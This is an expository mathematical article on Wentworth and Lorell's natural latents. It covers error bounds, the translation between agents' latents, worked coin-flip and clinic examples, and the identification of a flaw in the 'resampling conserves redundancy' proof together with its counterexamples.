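This is the stochastic bound that counts the mediation error only once, except that H(Λ'|X) replaces I(Λ;Λ'|X) and the quantity on the left is stronger. If X1 and X2 together nearly determine Λ', the deterministic theorem gives us a stronger conclusion with almost the same error bound. If Λ' contains a lot of noise, we have to use the stochastic theorem, which has a weaker conclusion.

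With many observables, a latent can fall between the two cases. Suppose someone flips a coin from the bag a thousand times. Any 999 flips almost certainly identify the coin, but a single flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the deterministic theorem gives a poor bound if we treat each flip as an observable. One solution is to split the flips into two batches of 500. An addendum that Wentworth and Lorell wrote in June 2024 contains another, which starts from the stochastic theorem and uses

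H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X) ≤ I(Λ';X|Λ) + H(Λ'|X)

The stochastic theorem bounds the first term on the right, and the second is small if all the observables together nearly determine Λ', even if no single one does. Batches are better for the flips, however, because the stochastic bound still grows with the number of observables.

In the exact case with two observables, the stronger condition costs us very little, because we can turn any stochastic natural latent Λ into a deterministic one. Under exact redundancy, X1 and X2 always give the same distribution for Λ. Let Λ* be that distribution, treated as a variable. Each observable determines Λ*, so it is a redund, and by the deterministic theorem Λ determines it too. Once we know Λ*, X gives no further information about Λ. It follows that

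P[X|Λ*] = P[X|Λ*,Λ] = P[X|Λ]

Since X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, they are also independent given Λ*, so Λ* is a natural latent that each observable determines.

This argument works only if the two distributions are identical. If they differ even slightly, X1 and X2 define two different variables, and neither observable necessarily determines the variable that the other defines.

### Least informative mediator, most informative redund

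A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so it can take either role in these theorems. Let Λ be a natural latent over X1 and X2, let M be any mediator, and let N be any redund. In the deterministic version,

H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2)

H(N|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(N|X1) + H(N|X2)

Every mediator nearly determines the natural latent, by the inequality for H(Λ|M), so the natural latent is the least informative mediator. The natural latent also nearly determines every redund, by the other inequality, so it is the most informative redund. Wentworth and Lorell call these properties minimality and maximality. A latent with small redundancy errors has minimality even if its mediation error is large, and a latent with a small mediation error has maximality even if its redundancy errors are large.

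For example, the complete history of the gas between two chunks mediates between them, and it contains far more than their temperature. By minimality, that history must nearly determine the suitably rounded temperature estimated from either chunk. Whether the temperature is above 50°C is a redund, as long as the gas isn't right at the threshold, so by maximality the natural latent must nearly determine it.

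Minimality also applies to systems that have no explicit latent. Suppose a system reads X1, keeps only a summary of it, and uses the summary to predict X2. The mediation error of the summary is I(X1;X2|summary), which is exactly the information about X2 lost by keeping the summary instead of X1. A good summary loses little, so it must nearly determine any natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will therefore often represent natural latents internally. The theorem gives a reason to expect the system to contain this information, but it doesn't show that the information would be easy to read.

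If Λ and Λ' are both deterministic natural latents, each is a mediator and each is a redund, so we can apply the theorem in both directions:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2)

H(Λ|Λ') ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ') + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2)

If every error is at most ε bits, each latent has at most 3ε bits of entropy given the other. Wentworth and Lorell call the latents approximately isomorphic. For example, if ε is 0.01, someone who knows one latent and guesses the most likely value of the other will be wrong at most about 2% of the time.

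Stochastic natural latents satisfy a weaker form of each result. If we redraw Λ given X, then for any mediator M,

I(Λ;X|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)

M therefore contains nearly all the information about X that the natural latent Λ contains. Since I(Λ;X) is at most I(M;X) + I(Λ;X|M), Λ's total information about X exceeds M's by at most the error. For a stochastic redund N, the same argument bounds I(N;X|Λ).

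Two stochastic natural latents therefore provide nearly the same information about X, but they may contain different noise. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a thousand flips of a biased coin, one natural latent is the bias, and another is the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. The bias doesn't determine the rainfall, so the latents are not isomorphic. The deterministic condition excludes the rainfall because neither batch of flips determines it.

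In the exact case we can also remove the noise by putting a latent into what Wentworth and Lorell call standard form. We replace each value of the latent with the distribution of X given that value. Values that give the same distribution merge, which removes the rainfall. Two exact natural latents, one of them redrawn, have the same standard form because P[X|Λ] and P[X|Λ'] both equal P[X|Λ,Λ'].

With small errors, the two distributions are only close, and standard form may not remove the noise. If the rainfall changed the predicted probability of heads by one part in a billion, standard form would keep the rainfall. The two latents could then make almost identical predictions even though one still had a lot of entropy given the other. This is why the June 2024 addendum requires X to nearly determine both latents before concluding that they are approximately isomorphic.

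### Translation between two agents

Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but use different latents, ΛA and ΛB. Both latents mediate, but Alice doesn't know what Bob's latent is. When can she be sure that her latent is a function of his?

By minimality, only Alice's latent needs to be natural. If her redundancy errors are at most εred and Bob's mediation error is at most εmed, then H(ΛA|ΛB) is at most εmed + 2εred, whatever else is in Bob's model.

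H(ΛA|ΛB) is defined only for a joint distribution over ΛA and ΛB, but the two latents belong to different models. A latent is a distribution P[Λ|X], and the agents agree on P[X], so Wentworth and Lorell have Bob add Alice's latent to his own model by copying P[ΛA|X]. This doesn't specify how ΛA and ΛB depend on each other given X. For deterministic natural latents, any joint distribution that fits both models gives the same bound, because the bound contains only quantities that involve one latent at a time.

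For stochastic natural latents, the agents have to settle the question. Alice can do this by redrawing her latent given X, which makes the joint distribution P[X] P[ΛA|X] P[ΛB|X]. Bob can then translate his latent into hers with

P[ΛA|ΛB] = Σ P[ΛA|X=x] P[X=x|ΛB]

where the sum runs over all values x of the observables. This formula exists for any two latents. If Alice's is natural, the value that Bob draws with it has nearly the right joint distribution with X, even though he doesn't look at X.

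Naturality is also necessary. Bob can use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 and X2 are trivially independent given X1. He can use X2 for the same reason. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in every case, it must be a function of X1 and also of X2, which is the deterministic redundancy condition. Her latent already mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

The approximate version works in the same way. Suppose Alice can guarantee that H(ΛA|ΛB) is at most δ for every exact mediator ΛB that Bob might choose. Taking ΛB to be X1 and then X2 shows that both of her redundancy errors are at most δ. Conversely, if both redundancy errors are at most δ, we can only prove a guarantee of 2δ.

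This result requires Alice's latent to mediate between X1 and X2. Without that assumption, she could always guarantee translation by choosing a constant, which is a function of every latent Bob could choose. A constant mediates only if X1 and X2 are already independent.

With three or more observables, Bob can't use X1 alone, because X2 and X3 may depend on each other given X1. He can use all the observables except one, because that leaves only one variable uncertain. *minimal motivation of natural latents* concludes from this that Alice's latent must be a function of the remaining observables, whichever one is left out. That implies weak redundancy, but weak redundancy alone guarantees only that her latent is a stochastic function of Bob's.

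The addendum's inequality closes this gap in the exact case. If the observables still determine ΛA when any one of them is left out, then X also determines ΛA, so H(ΛA|X) and the independence error are both zero. The stochastic theorem then gives H(ΛA|ΛB) = 0, so the condition this argument shows to be necessary is also sufficient. The September 2025 paper avoids the complication by stating the translation theorem for a pair of observables.

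### The same predictions and the same observables

All the errors in these theorems are averages under one distribution, so Alice and Bob have to agree on P[X]. Wentworth and Lorell allow them to make different predictions about any other observables, as long as they agree about X1 and X2.

The translation theorem assumes exact agreement, but we can relax this a little with the Factorization Transfer Rule. Suppose Alice's distribution P[X] is the true one, Bob's is Q[X], and DKL(P[X] || Q[X]) is at most δ. Suppose also that Bob's latent mediates exactly in his own model. If we attach his latent to the true distribution by using Q[ΛB|X], the KL divergence between the two joint distributions is still at most δ, because they differ only in the distribution of X. Factorization Transfer then shows that Bob's latent mediates under P to within δ. It follows that

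H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ δ + H(ΛA|X1) + H(ΛA|X2)

The direction of the KL divergence matters. If Bob's model assigns zero probability to something that actually happens, δ is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

The agents must also divide the world into observables in the same way, and near agreement isn't enough. Suppose two witnesses always agree about whether a car was red and whether it turned left, and these two facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false. Alice treats each witness's statement as one observable. Each statement contains both facts, so the pair of facts is an exact natural latent of 2 bits. Bob groups the two reports about the colour into one observable and the two reports about the turn into another. His observables are independent, so a constant mediates between them, but it leaves all 2 bits of Alice's latent uncertain.

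Both agents have the same joint distribution over the same four reports, and each agent's latent is natural for that agent's division of the reports. The theorem doesn't apply because Bob's constant doesn't mediate between Alice's observables. A reviewer of Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post listed the choice of observables as a limitation, since the posts give no method for picking them out of a general stream of data. The theorems take the division as given, but an agent learning from raw data has to find one first.

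## How good are the error bounds in worked examples?

The bounds are easiest to judge on an example where we can also compute the true error. Wentworth and Lorell chose a coin whose bias Λ (its probability of heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first 1,000 flips form batch X1, and the next 1,000 form X2. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The redund, Λ', is the median of the first batch, which records whether most of its flips were heads (a tie counts as heads). Unless the coin is close to fair, both batches will almost certainly have the same median, so the bias should nearly determine Λ'.

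### The median of a thousand flips

The mediation error is zero, and so is H(Λ'|X1), because the first batch determines its own median. The only error left is H(Λ'|X2), the uncertainty about the first batch's median given only the second batch.

Let N1 and N2 be the numbers of heads in the two batches, and let n be 1,000. Under the uniform prior, N2 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1,000. Given N2, the distribution of N1 is

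P[N1 | N2] = n! / (N1! (n − N1)!) × (n + 1)! / (N2! (n − N2)!) × (N1 + N2)! (2n − N1 − N2)! / (2n + 1)!

The factor n! / (N1! (n − N1)!) counts the orders in which N1 heads can occur. The rest of the formula is the probability of any one of those orders, averaged over the possible biases given the second batch. Adding up the probabilities for every N1 of at least 500 gives the probability that the first median is heads. We then average the entropy of that yes-or-no outcome over all 1,001 values of N2. Wentworth and Lorell computed this with a short Python script and got 0.058 bits.

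Almost all of this comes from coins that are close to fair. If the second batch has exactly 500 heads, the first median is equally likely to be heads or tails, and the entropy is 1 bit. With 520 heads, the first median is heads with probability about 0.82, and the entropy is 0.68 bits. With 550 heads, the entropy is less than 0.1 bits, and with 600 the first median is almost certainly heads.

Wentworth and Lorell's sanity check uses the same observation. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 1/√1000, or about 0.03. The median is therefore uncertain only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, and the prior probability of that is 0.06. In that range the median has about 1 bit of entropy, so its average entropy should be about 0.06 bits.

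The general bound from 2023 is twice the sum of the errors, or 0.12 bits. The 2025 paper's εmed + 2εred gives the same number. Both formulas use the larger redundancy error for both batches, although the first batch has no error at all. If we keep the two errors separate, as in the previous section, the bound is

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.058

The true value of H(Λ'|Λ) is about 0.041 bits, so the careful bound is too large by a factor of about √2. Predicting the first batch from the second involves twice the variance of predicting it from the known bias, because chance affects both batches instead of only the first. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so batches of 4,000 flips would halve them.

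### A thousand rolls or two blocks of 500

Because the stochastic theorem's bound adds up n redundancy errors, it can be too large to be useful even when each error is tiny.

To get numbers for Wentworth and Lorell's example of 1,000 die rolls, let Λ' record whether at least half of the rolls were even, and suppose that the probability of an even roll is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Any 999 rolls determine Λ' unless exactly 499 of them are even. That happens with probability 1/1,000, and then Λ' depends on the missing roll, which leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty. Each redundancy error is therefore about 0.001 bits, and the thousand errors add up to about 1 bit. The bound is useless because Λ' has only 1 bit of entropy.

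If we instead treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, each block leaves about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about Λ', and the bound is 0.08 bits. The true error given the bias is again 0.041 bits. The sum over single rolls is so large because hundreds of rolls are decisive at once in a near tie, and the sum counts the tie once for each of them. With grouping, any mediation error also enters the bound once instead of 999 times.

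Grouping the rolls makes the stochastic bound slightly worse when the latent is the die's bias, which is an exact mediator, though Wentworth and Lorell expected it to help. The bias has five free parameters. Leaving out one roll in a thousand loses about 0.0036 bits of information about them, or 3.6 bits summed over all the rolls. Leaving out one of two blocks loses 2.5 bits, or 5 bits in total. As *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) explains for a coin, doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, and halving a variance is always worth half a bit. More rolls don't reduce this error, because however many digits of the bias one block determines, the other block still refines the next ones. Grouping helps with latents like Λ' that don't depend on those digits.

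### Why the exact frequency fails

After a thousand rolls, the exact share of even rolls is nearly always within a few hundredths of the bias. But like the exact frequencies of a die's faces, the share isn't a natural latent, because together with 999 of the rolls it determines whether the last one was even. Without the last roll, the share is uncertain by about 0.72 bits, the average entropy of whether a single roll is odd or even. Leaving out that roll loses only 0.0007 bits of information about the bias, a thousand times less.

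The fine digits matter. One roll changes the share by 0.001, but given all the rolls, the bias of a nearly fair die still has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a value drawn from this distribution hides the effect of any single roll. Wentworth and Lorell call this small remaining uncertainty "load-bearing" and say that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from overlooking it.

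### The trade-off between the two errors

We can also deliberately remove a latent's fine digits. This lowers the redundancy error, because those digits can't be determined from one batch alone, but it raises the mediation error once it removes information that the batches share. The table shows the errors in bits for several latents over the two batches of 1,000 coin flips, using the stochastic version of redundancy.

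| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy given X1 | Redundancy given X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of heads in X1 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| The bias | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The bias, blurred | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Which tenth of the range the share of heads in X1 falls in | 1.0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Which quarter it falls in | 2.0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| The median of X1 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.058 |
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |

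The blurred bias is a random draw centred on the share of heads in all 2,000 flips, with three times the bias's posterior variance given those flips. The median works well as a redund but poorly as a natural latent, because it leaves 2.9 of the 3.9 shared bits unexplained.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an identity that every row of the table satisfies. For any latent and any two observables,

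I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) − I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(Λ;X) − I(X1;X2)

The right-hand side compares the information in the latent with the information that the observables share. If the latent contains more, the total redundancy error must exceed the mediation error by the difference, and if it contains less, the mediation error must be the larger by that amount. For latents that the observables determine, I(Λ;X) is the entropy of the latent. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that among such latents of a given entropy, the one with the most total information about the individual observables has both the lowest mediation error and the lowest total redundancy error. The two errors therefore trade off only through the choice of entropy.

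For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the 2026 post gives a formula for the full trade-off between mediation error and redundancy error. Let r be the correlation that remains between the variables once the latent is known. The mediation error is ½ log(1/(1 − r²)), and the smallest redundancy error that any latent can achieve for both observables is ½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)). If ρ is 0.9, the smallest redundancy error under exact mediation is 0.46 bits. Allowing a mediation error of 0.08 bits reduces it by 0.2 bits, to 0.26.

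As ρ approaches 1, the error required for exact mediation rises towards half a bit, and the best balance approaches 0.21 bits for each error. But if the variables are identical, both errors can be zero. This jump occurs because any noise, however small, makes two continuous readings differ in their fine digits.

A discrete latent doesn't have this problem. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers two copies of a fair bit, except that one copy is replaced by a fresh random bit 1% of the time. The copies still share 0.955 bits, but only a constant can be computed exactly from each of them. Either copy still works as an approximate latent, because it mediates exactly and the other copy leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. This error goes to zero as the noise does.

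### Two flips of an unknown coin

Sometimes the observables contain too little data for any useful natural latent. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias only twice, again with a uniform prior. The bias mediates exactly, but one flip gives very little information about it, and the other adds 0.197 bits. A constant does better than the bias, because its mediation error is just the information the two flips share, which is 0.082 bits.

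An error of 0.082 bits would be good for the batches, where a constant has an error of 3.9 bits. Here the error is small only because there was hardly anything to explain. Wentworth and Lorell use this example to show that natural latents don't always exist to a good approximation. They add that a most informative redund may still exist. For the two flips, that redund is a constant because every combination of results is possible.

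### When the agents' predictions are close but not equal

In all these examples, everyone uses the same distribution of the observables. We would like Alice's and Bob's natural latents to contain nearly the same information even if their distributions are only close in KL divergence, but Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) shows that they may not.

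Let X1 and X2 be strings of a million bits, the input and output of a communication channel. Under the distribution P0, X1 is random and the channel works perfectly, so X2 is a copy of X1. Under Q0, the channel is broken, so the two strings are random and independent. Alice's distribution P is almost P0 but gives Q0 a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Bob's distribution Q is almost Q0 but gives P0 the same probability.

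Alice's latent is X1, which mediates exactly. X2 determines X1 except when the channel is broken, so her largest error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ times a million bits, or a billionth of a bit. Bob's latent is a constant, which is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error under Q of about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are therefore very nearly natural, even though Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

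The KL divergence between P and Q is only about 50 bits in either direction, because a typical outcome under one distribution is 2⁵⁰ times less likely under the other. In general, with N-bit strings and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the latents have errors of about N/2ᴹ bits and the divergence is about M bits. (The post gives the general divergence as 2⁻ᴹ, which seems to be a slip, since its own example has M = 50 and a divergence of 50 bits.)

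In the previous section, we bounded the effect of a disagreement by assuming that Bob's latent mediates exactly under Q. Bob's constant mediates almost exactly under Q, and all of its error comes from the rare case in which the strings match. Under P, the strings normally match, and the constant's mediation error is a million bits.

Several readers doubted that this was a defect. One compared it to a short paper that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain, after which researchers should change their concepts. The same reader pointed out that P and Q describe very different worlds, unlike two slightly different sets of training data. Fifty bits of evidence is enough to overturn odds of 10¹⁵ to one.

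The problem also arises when the divergence is small. Suppose Alice thinks the channel works one time in a thousand, and Bob still thinks it works one time in 10¹⁵. DKL(P || Q) is now only 0.04 bits, and the divergence in the other direction is even smaller. Let Alice's latent be the common string if the strings match and a blank if they don't. Its largest error is 0.011 bits. Yet it contains about 1,000 bits of information, while Bob's constant latent still contains none.

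In the original example, this match-or-blank latent is natural under both P and Q, with errors about 20,000 times smaller than those of X1 and the constant. Alice and Bob would agree if each looked for the best natural latent instead of accepting any good one.

Wentworth and Lorell considered a similar remedy, a latent that anyone can construct from the distribution by redrawing each observable given only the others. In the original example, Alice's and Bob's versions of this latent still differ by about a million bits in how much information they give about X, but for a typical value of the latent, the two agents' predictions about X differ by only about 100 bits.

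A July 2024 addition to the post proved that this kind of agreement holds generally. By the chain rule, the divergence between the agents' joint distributions of observables and latent is DKL(P || Q) plus one term for each redrawn observable. Each term is at most DKL(P || Q), so the total is at most (n + 1) times DKL(P || Q), where n is the number of observables, and the predictions given the latent can't differ by more than that on average. The bound for the two strings is 150 bits. Wentworth and Lorell called the bound mediocre and thought it could be improved.

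### A partial repair for mixtures

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (August 2024) approaches the problem from the other direction, starting with a latent that is natural over a mixture. It addresses what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car. The theorem concerns distributions P1, ..., Pk, mixed with weights α1, ..., αk, and a latent with one fixed rule P[Λ|X]. If the latent is natural over the mixture, and stays natural when the weights change, it should also be natural over each Pj separately.

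A reader gave the example of a trading firm that averages several models of share prices. If "market factors" are a natural latent for the average whatever weights the firm uses, then every model must take them into account. A model that returns random prices would break the condition.

For redundancy, the theorem needs only one set of weights. The latent follows the same rule under every Pj, so the mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the separate errors. None of them is negative, so

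error under Pj ≤ (error under the mixture) / αj

The error at most doubles when the two weights are equal, but it can grow by a factor of 10¹⁵ when one weight is 2⁻⁵⁰. The error for Alice's original latent X1 grows by that factor, from a billionth of a bit under P to a million bits under Q0.

Mediation is harder, because mixing can hide a dependence. The post gives two versions of the condition on the weights. The stronger one requires the latent to be natural to within ε for all weights, and the conclusion follows immediately because we can put all the weight on one distribution. The match-or-blank latent is natural to within 1 bit for any mixture of P0 and Q0, while X1 and the constant each have an error of a million bits for some weights.

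The weaker version requires the latent to be natural for one set of weights, and small changes in those weights must have no first-order effect on the error. This isn't enough for mediation. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that are always equal under P1 and always different under P2, and let the latent be a constant. In an equal mixture of P1 and P2, the bits are independent, so the mediation error is zero. Zero is the minimum, so small changes in the weights have no first-order effect. But under P1 or P2 alone, each bit determines the other, so the error is 1 bit.

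The published proof makes an error when it splits the mixture inside a logarithm. It averages the logarithm under one of the distributions, then treats each piece as an average under that piece's own distribution. Even a noticeable change in the weights might not reveal the problem, since weights of 0.6 and 0.4 raise the mixture's mediation error to only 0.03 bits.

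## Can factorizations be imposed one after another?

The rules so far keep P fixed and bound how badly it violates a new diagram. Sometimes it would be easier to change P slightly so that one diagram holds exactly, then continue the proof with the new distribution. This only helps if the new distribution still approximately satisfies the other diagrams.

Suppose a latent Λ is approximately redundant over X1 and X2 in the stochastic sense. The diagram X2 → X1 → Λ has error I(Λ;X2|X1), and X1 → X2 → Λ has error I(Λ;X1|X2). If we replace Λ with a latent Λ' drawn from P[Λ|X1], the joint distribution becomes P[X1, X2] P[Λ|X1], so X2 → X1 → Λ' holds exactly. Does X1 → X2 → Λ' still hold approximately?

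Redrawing a latent from all the observables leaves the joint distribution of the latent and the observables unchanged, so this question does not arise. Redrawing from X1 alone can change that distribution. If both redundancy errors are zero, P[Λ|X1] and P[Λ|X2] are the same, and the new latent has the same joint distribution with the observables as the old one. If both errors are small, we expect only a small change.

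In many cases, imposing one factorization increases the error of another. For the hidden bit with two noisy copies, each wrong with probability 0.1, both redundancy errors are 0.21 bits. Redrawing the bit from the first copy reduces the error of X2 → X1 → Λ' to zero, but raises the error of X1 → X2 → Λ' to 0.33 bits and the mediation error from zero to 0.12 bits.

### The claim and its proof

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a general bound in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They claimed that if both of the original redundancy errors are at most ε, the error of X1 → X2 → Λ' is at most 9ε. (The post redraws the latent from X2 instead of X1, which only swaps the names.) Their proof had three steps.

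1. Scale the errors down. Hide the latent behind a blank most of the time, so that it shows its value with probability p and a blank otherwise. A blank gives no information about anything, so every error in the theorem, old or new, shrinks to p times its former size. Any violation of the bound would therefore give another violation with errors as small as we like. So it should be enough to prove the bound for very small errors.
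2. Replace KL divergence with a distance. If two distributions are close, DKL(P || Q) in nats is approximately 2 Σ (√P − √Q)². (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary squared distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. Unlike KL divergence, the distance itself obeys the triangle inequality.
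3. Add up three distances. The error we want to bound corresponds to the distance from P[Λ|X1] to P[Λ'|X2]. We can get from one to the other through P[Λ|X] and P[Λ|X2].

The two original errors bound the distances from P[Λ|X1] to P[Λ|X] and from P[Λ|X] to P[Λ|X2] by √(ε/2) each, on average. The remaining distance is from P[Λ|X2] to P[Λ'|X2], which are the averages of P[Λ|X] and P[Λ|X1], respectively, over the values of X1 that can occur with X2. Averaging two sets of distributions in the same way can't move them farther apart, so this distance is also at most √(ε/2). The three distances add up to at most 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of that is 9ε.

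A numerical search seemed to support the theorem. The worst new error Wentworth and Lorell found was about four times the sum of the original errors, which would be at most 8ε. In those worst cases, one original error was five to ten times the other, so they expected a better proof to lower the bound to about 4ε.

### Where the proof breaks

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to work on a related bounty problem, but Wentworth and Lorell published a solution just before they began. Harwood and Gillen decided to study the proof and improve its constants instead. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), they recount that after about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in the proof, then spent several days checking it.

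The flaw is that scaling does not bring Q/P closer to 1, which the approximation requires for every outcome that matters. This requirement is stronger than P and Q being close overall. Scaling multiplies the probability of an outcome by p under both distributions, so Q/P stays the same however small p is.

For example, suppose P gives one outcome a small probability z, Q gives it z/100, and a single other outcome has the rest. As z shrinks, the distributions become arbitrarily close. But the KL divergence stays at about 3.6z nats and twice the squared distance at about 1.6z, so the second never becomes a better approximation of the first. If Q gives the outcome z/1,000,000 instead, the two numbers are about 12.8z and 2.0z. No constant multiple of the squared distance bounds the KL divergence in every case, because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's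 two probabilities, while the distance levels off.

Harwood and Gillen reported this in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* in October 2025. The first reply was that the neglected third-order term still goes to zero, because it is multiplied by the probability of the outcome. It does, but the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate, so the neglected part stays the same fraction of the total. Wentworth and Lorell accepted the objection after working through the algebra and the code.

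Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. Both pairs had seen such distributions before, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but had mistaken the results for rounding errors. Gillen spent a day looking for the bug in his code. They were convinced only after switching to arbitrary-precision software.

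Wentworth and Lorell then found that, with some of the example's probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, raising one of the other parameters made the ratio grow without limit, so the theorem fails for any constant. In their own search, the new error had never been much more than the sum of all three original errors, including the mediation error, but in one of Harwood and Gillen's examples it was 3.39 times that sum. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

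### A counterexample to check by hand

A smaller example shows the same failure. Half the patients at a clinic have infection v and half have infection w, and X2 records which. X1 is the result of a quick test, either a or b, and Λ records whether the patient has a rash.

With infection w, the test always gives a, and half the patients have a rash. With infection v, nobody has a rash, and the test gives a by mistake with small probability α and b otherwise. The table shows how the probabilities change when we redraw the rash from the test result alone. Entries in the last column that begin with "about" are accurate when α is small.

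| Infection | Test | Rash | Original probability | After redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | b | no | (1 − α)/2 | (1 − α)/2 |
| v | a | no | α/2 | about α/4 |
| v | a | yes | 0 | about α/4 |
| w | a | no | 1/4 | about 1/4 |
| w | a | yes | 1/4 | about 1/4 |

The original error I(Λ;X1|X2) is exactly zero, because once we know the infection, the test gives no further information about the rash. If we know only that the test gave a, the chance of a rash is almost exactly one half. Learning that the infection is v then rules out a rash, which gives 1 bit of information. This happens for a fraction α/2 of patients, so the other original error, I(Λ;X2|X1), is about α/2 bits, or 0.35α nats.

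After redrawing, a patient with infection v and a mistaken test result has a rash half the time. Someone who knows only that the infection is v gives a rash probability of about α/2, while someone who also knows that the test gave a gives it probability of about 1/2. The log-ratio is log(1/α), and it applies to a fraction α/4 of the patients. The other cases add only a little, and the new error is

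I(Λ';X1|X2) ≈ (α/4) × (log(1/α) + 0.44) bits

In nats, the leading term is α ln(1/α)/4. Dividing by the original error of α/2 bits gives a ratio of about (log₂(1/α) + 0.44)/2. The ratio is 3.5 when α is 1/100, 6.9 when α is 1/10,000, and 10.2 when α is 1/1,000,000. It passes 9 when α is about 1/190,000, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero.

All these errors are tiny. When α is one in a million, the original error is half a millionth of a bit and the new one is about five millionths. The theorem fails because the new error does not stay in proportion to the old one.

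The theorem also requires every combination of values to have positive probability, and the table contains a zero. We can fix this by mixing in a uniform distribution with a weight far smaller than α. For variables with finitely many values, entropies change continuously with the probabilities, so we can keep the ratio as close to 10.2 as we like.

The proof goes wrong only when it converts squared Hellinger distance back to KL divergence, after the triangle inequality has been applied correctly. If we measure both errors by twice the squared Hellinger distance, the new error is about 1.9 times the original for every small α. Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, from the end of October 2025, proves a version of the theorem with a different measure of error.

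A reader of that post explained the failure in general terms. The assumptions bound averages under P, and an outcome that hardly ever occurs under P may barely affect those averages. But the conclusion is about an average under the redrawn distribution, where the same outcome may be much more common. In the clinic example, that outcome is a patient with infection v and a rash.

The rash isn't a natural latent, because the test and the infection remain strongly dependent given the rash, with a mediation error of 0.69 bits. The counterexample still holds, since the theorem assumed only redundancy.

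### What does hold

While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell proved a related theorem about imposing one redundancy diagram after the other. Let X stand for both observables. Let Q be the distribution after redrawing the latent from X1, and let R be the distribution after redrawing it again from X2:

Q = P[X] P[Λ|X1]

R = P[X] Q[Λ|X2]

Here Q[Λ|X2] is the average of P[Λ|X1] over the values of X1 that can occur with X2. The theorem bounds the KL divergence from P to R by the sum of the two original errors:

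DKL(P || R) ≤ I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)

For the proof, multiply and divide by P[Λ|X2] inside the logarithm:

DKL(P || R) = E[ log( P[Λ|X] / P[Λ|X2] ) ] + E[ log( P[Λ|X2] / Q[Λ|X2] ) ]

The average on the left is I(Λ;X1|X2). Since P and Q give X2 the same distribution, the average on the right is DKL(P[X2,Λ] || Q[X2,Λ]). Ignoring X1 can't increase a KL divergence, so the right-hand average is at most DKL(P || Q), which is I(Λ;X2|X1). Wentworth and Lorell used the log-sum inequality for this last step, which gives the same bound.

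The argument also works if we replace Q with any other starting distribution that has the same P[X]. So we can keep redrawing the latent from X1 and X2 in turn, and each redraw adds at most the original error of the diagram it imposes. After three redraws, starting with X1, the divergence from P is at most 2·I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

The 9ε claim still doesn't follow from this. The theorem bounds DKL(P || R), but the error of X1 → X2 → Λ' is DKL(Q || R), because Λ' has the distribution Q. At the clinic, DKL(P || R) is about 0.36α bits, below the bound of α/2, but DKL(Q || R) is about 5.1α bits when α is one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from patients with infection v and a rash, who contribute nothing to DKL(P || R) because they have probability zero under P.

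Wentworth and Lorell had hoped that the theorem would hold for any pair of diagrams, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples. A simpler counterexample, which can be checked by hand, uses four copies of one fair bit, X1 to X4. Diagram A leaves X1 unconnected and joins the others as X2 → X3 → X4, and its error is 1 bit. Diagram B has arrows from X1 to each of the others and holds exactly.

If we impose A, X1 becomes a separate fair bit, while X2, X3 and X4 still equal one another. If we then impose B, X2, X3 and X4 keep only their dependence on X1, which A has already removed, so the result is four independent fair bits. This distribution gives all zeros and all ones a probability of 1/16 each, while P gives them 1/2 each. The divergence from P is therefore 3 bits, although the two errors add up to only 1 bit. With n copies, the divergence is n − 1 bits and the errors still add up to 1 bit,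 so no fixed multiple of their sum bounds the divergence for every pair of diagrams.

The decomposition behind the Factorization Transfer Rule shows why the two cases differ. The divergence from P to the final distribution is B's error plus one term for each variable, which compares the variable's conditional distribution under P with its conditional distribution after imposing A. Each term is at most A's error, so with n variables the divergence is at most B's error plus n times A's. For the four copies, the terms for X2, X3 and X4 each count the same missing bit.

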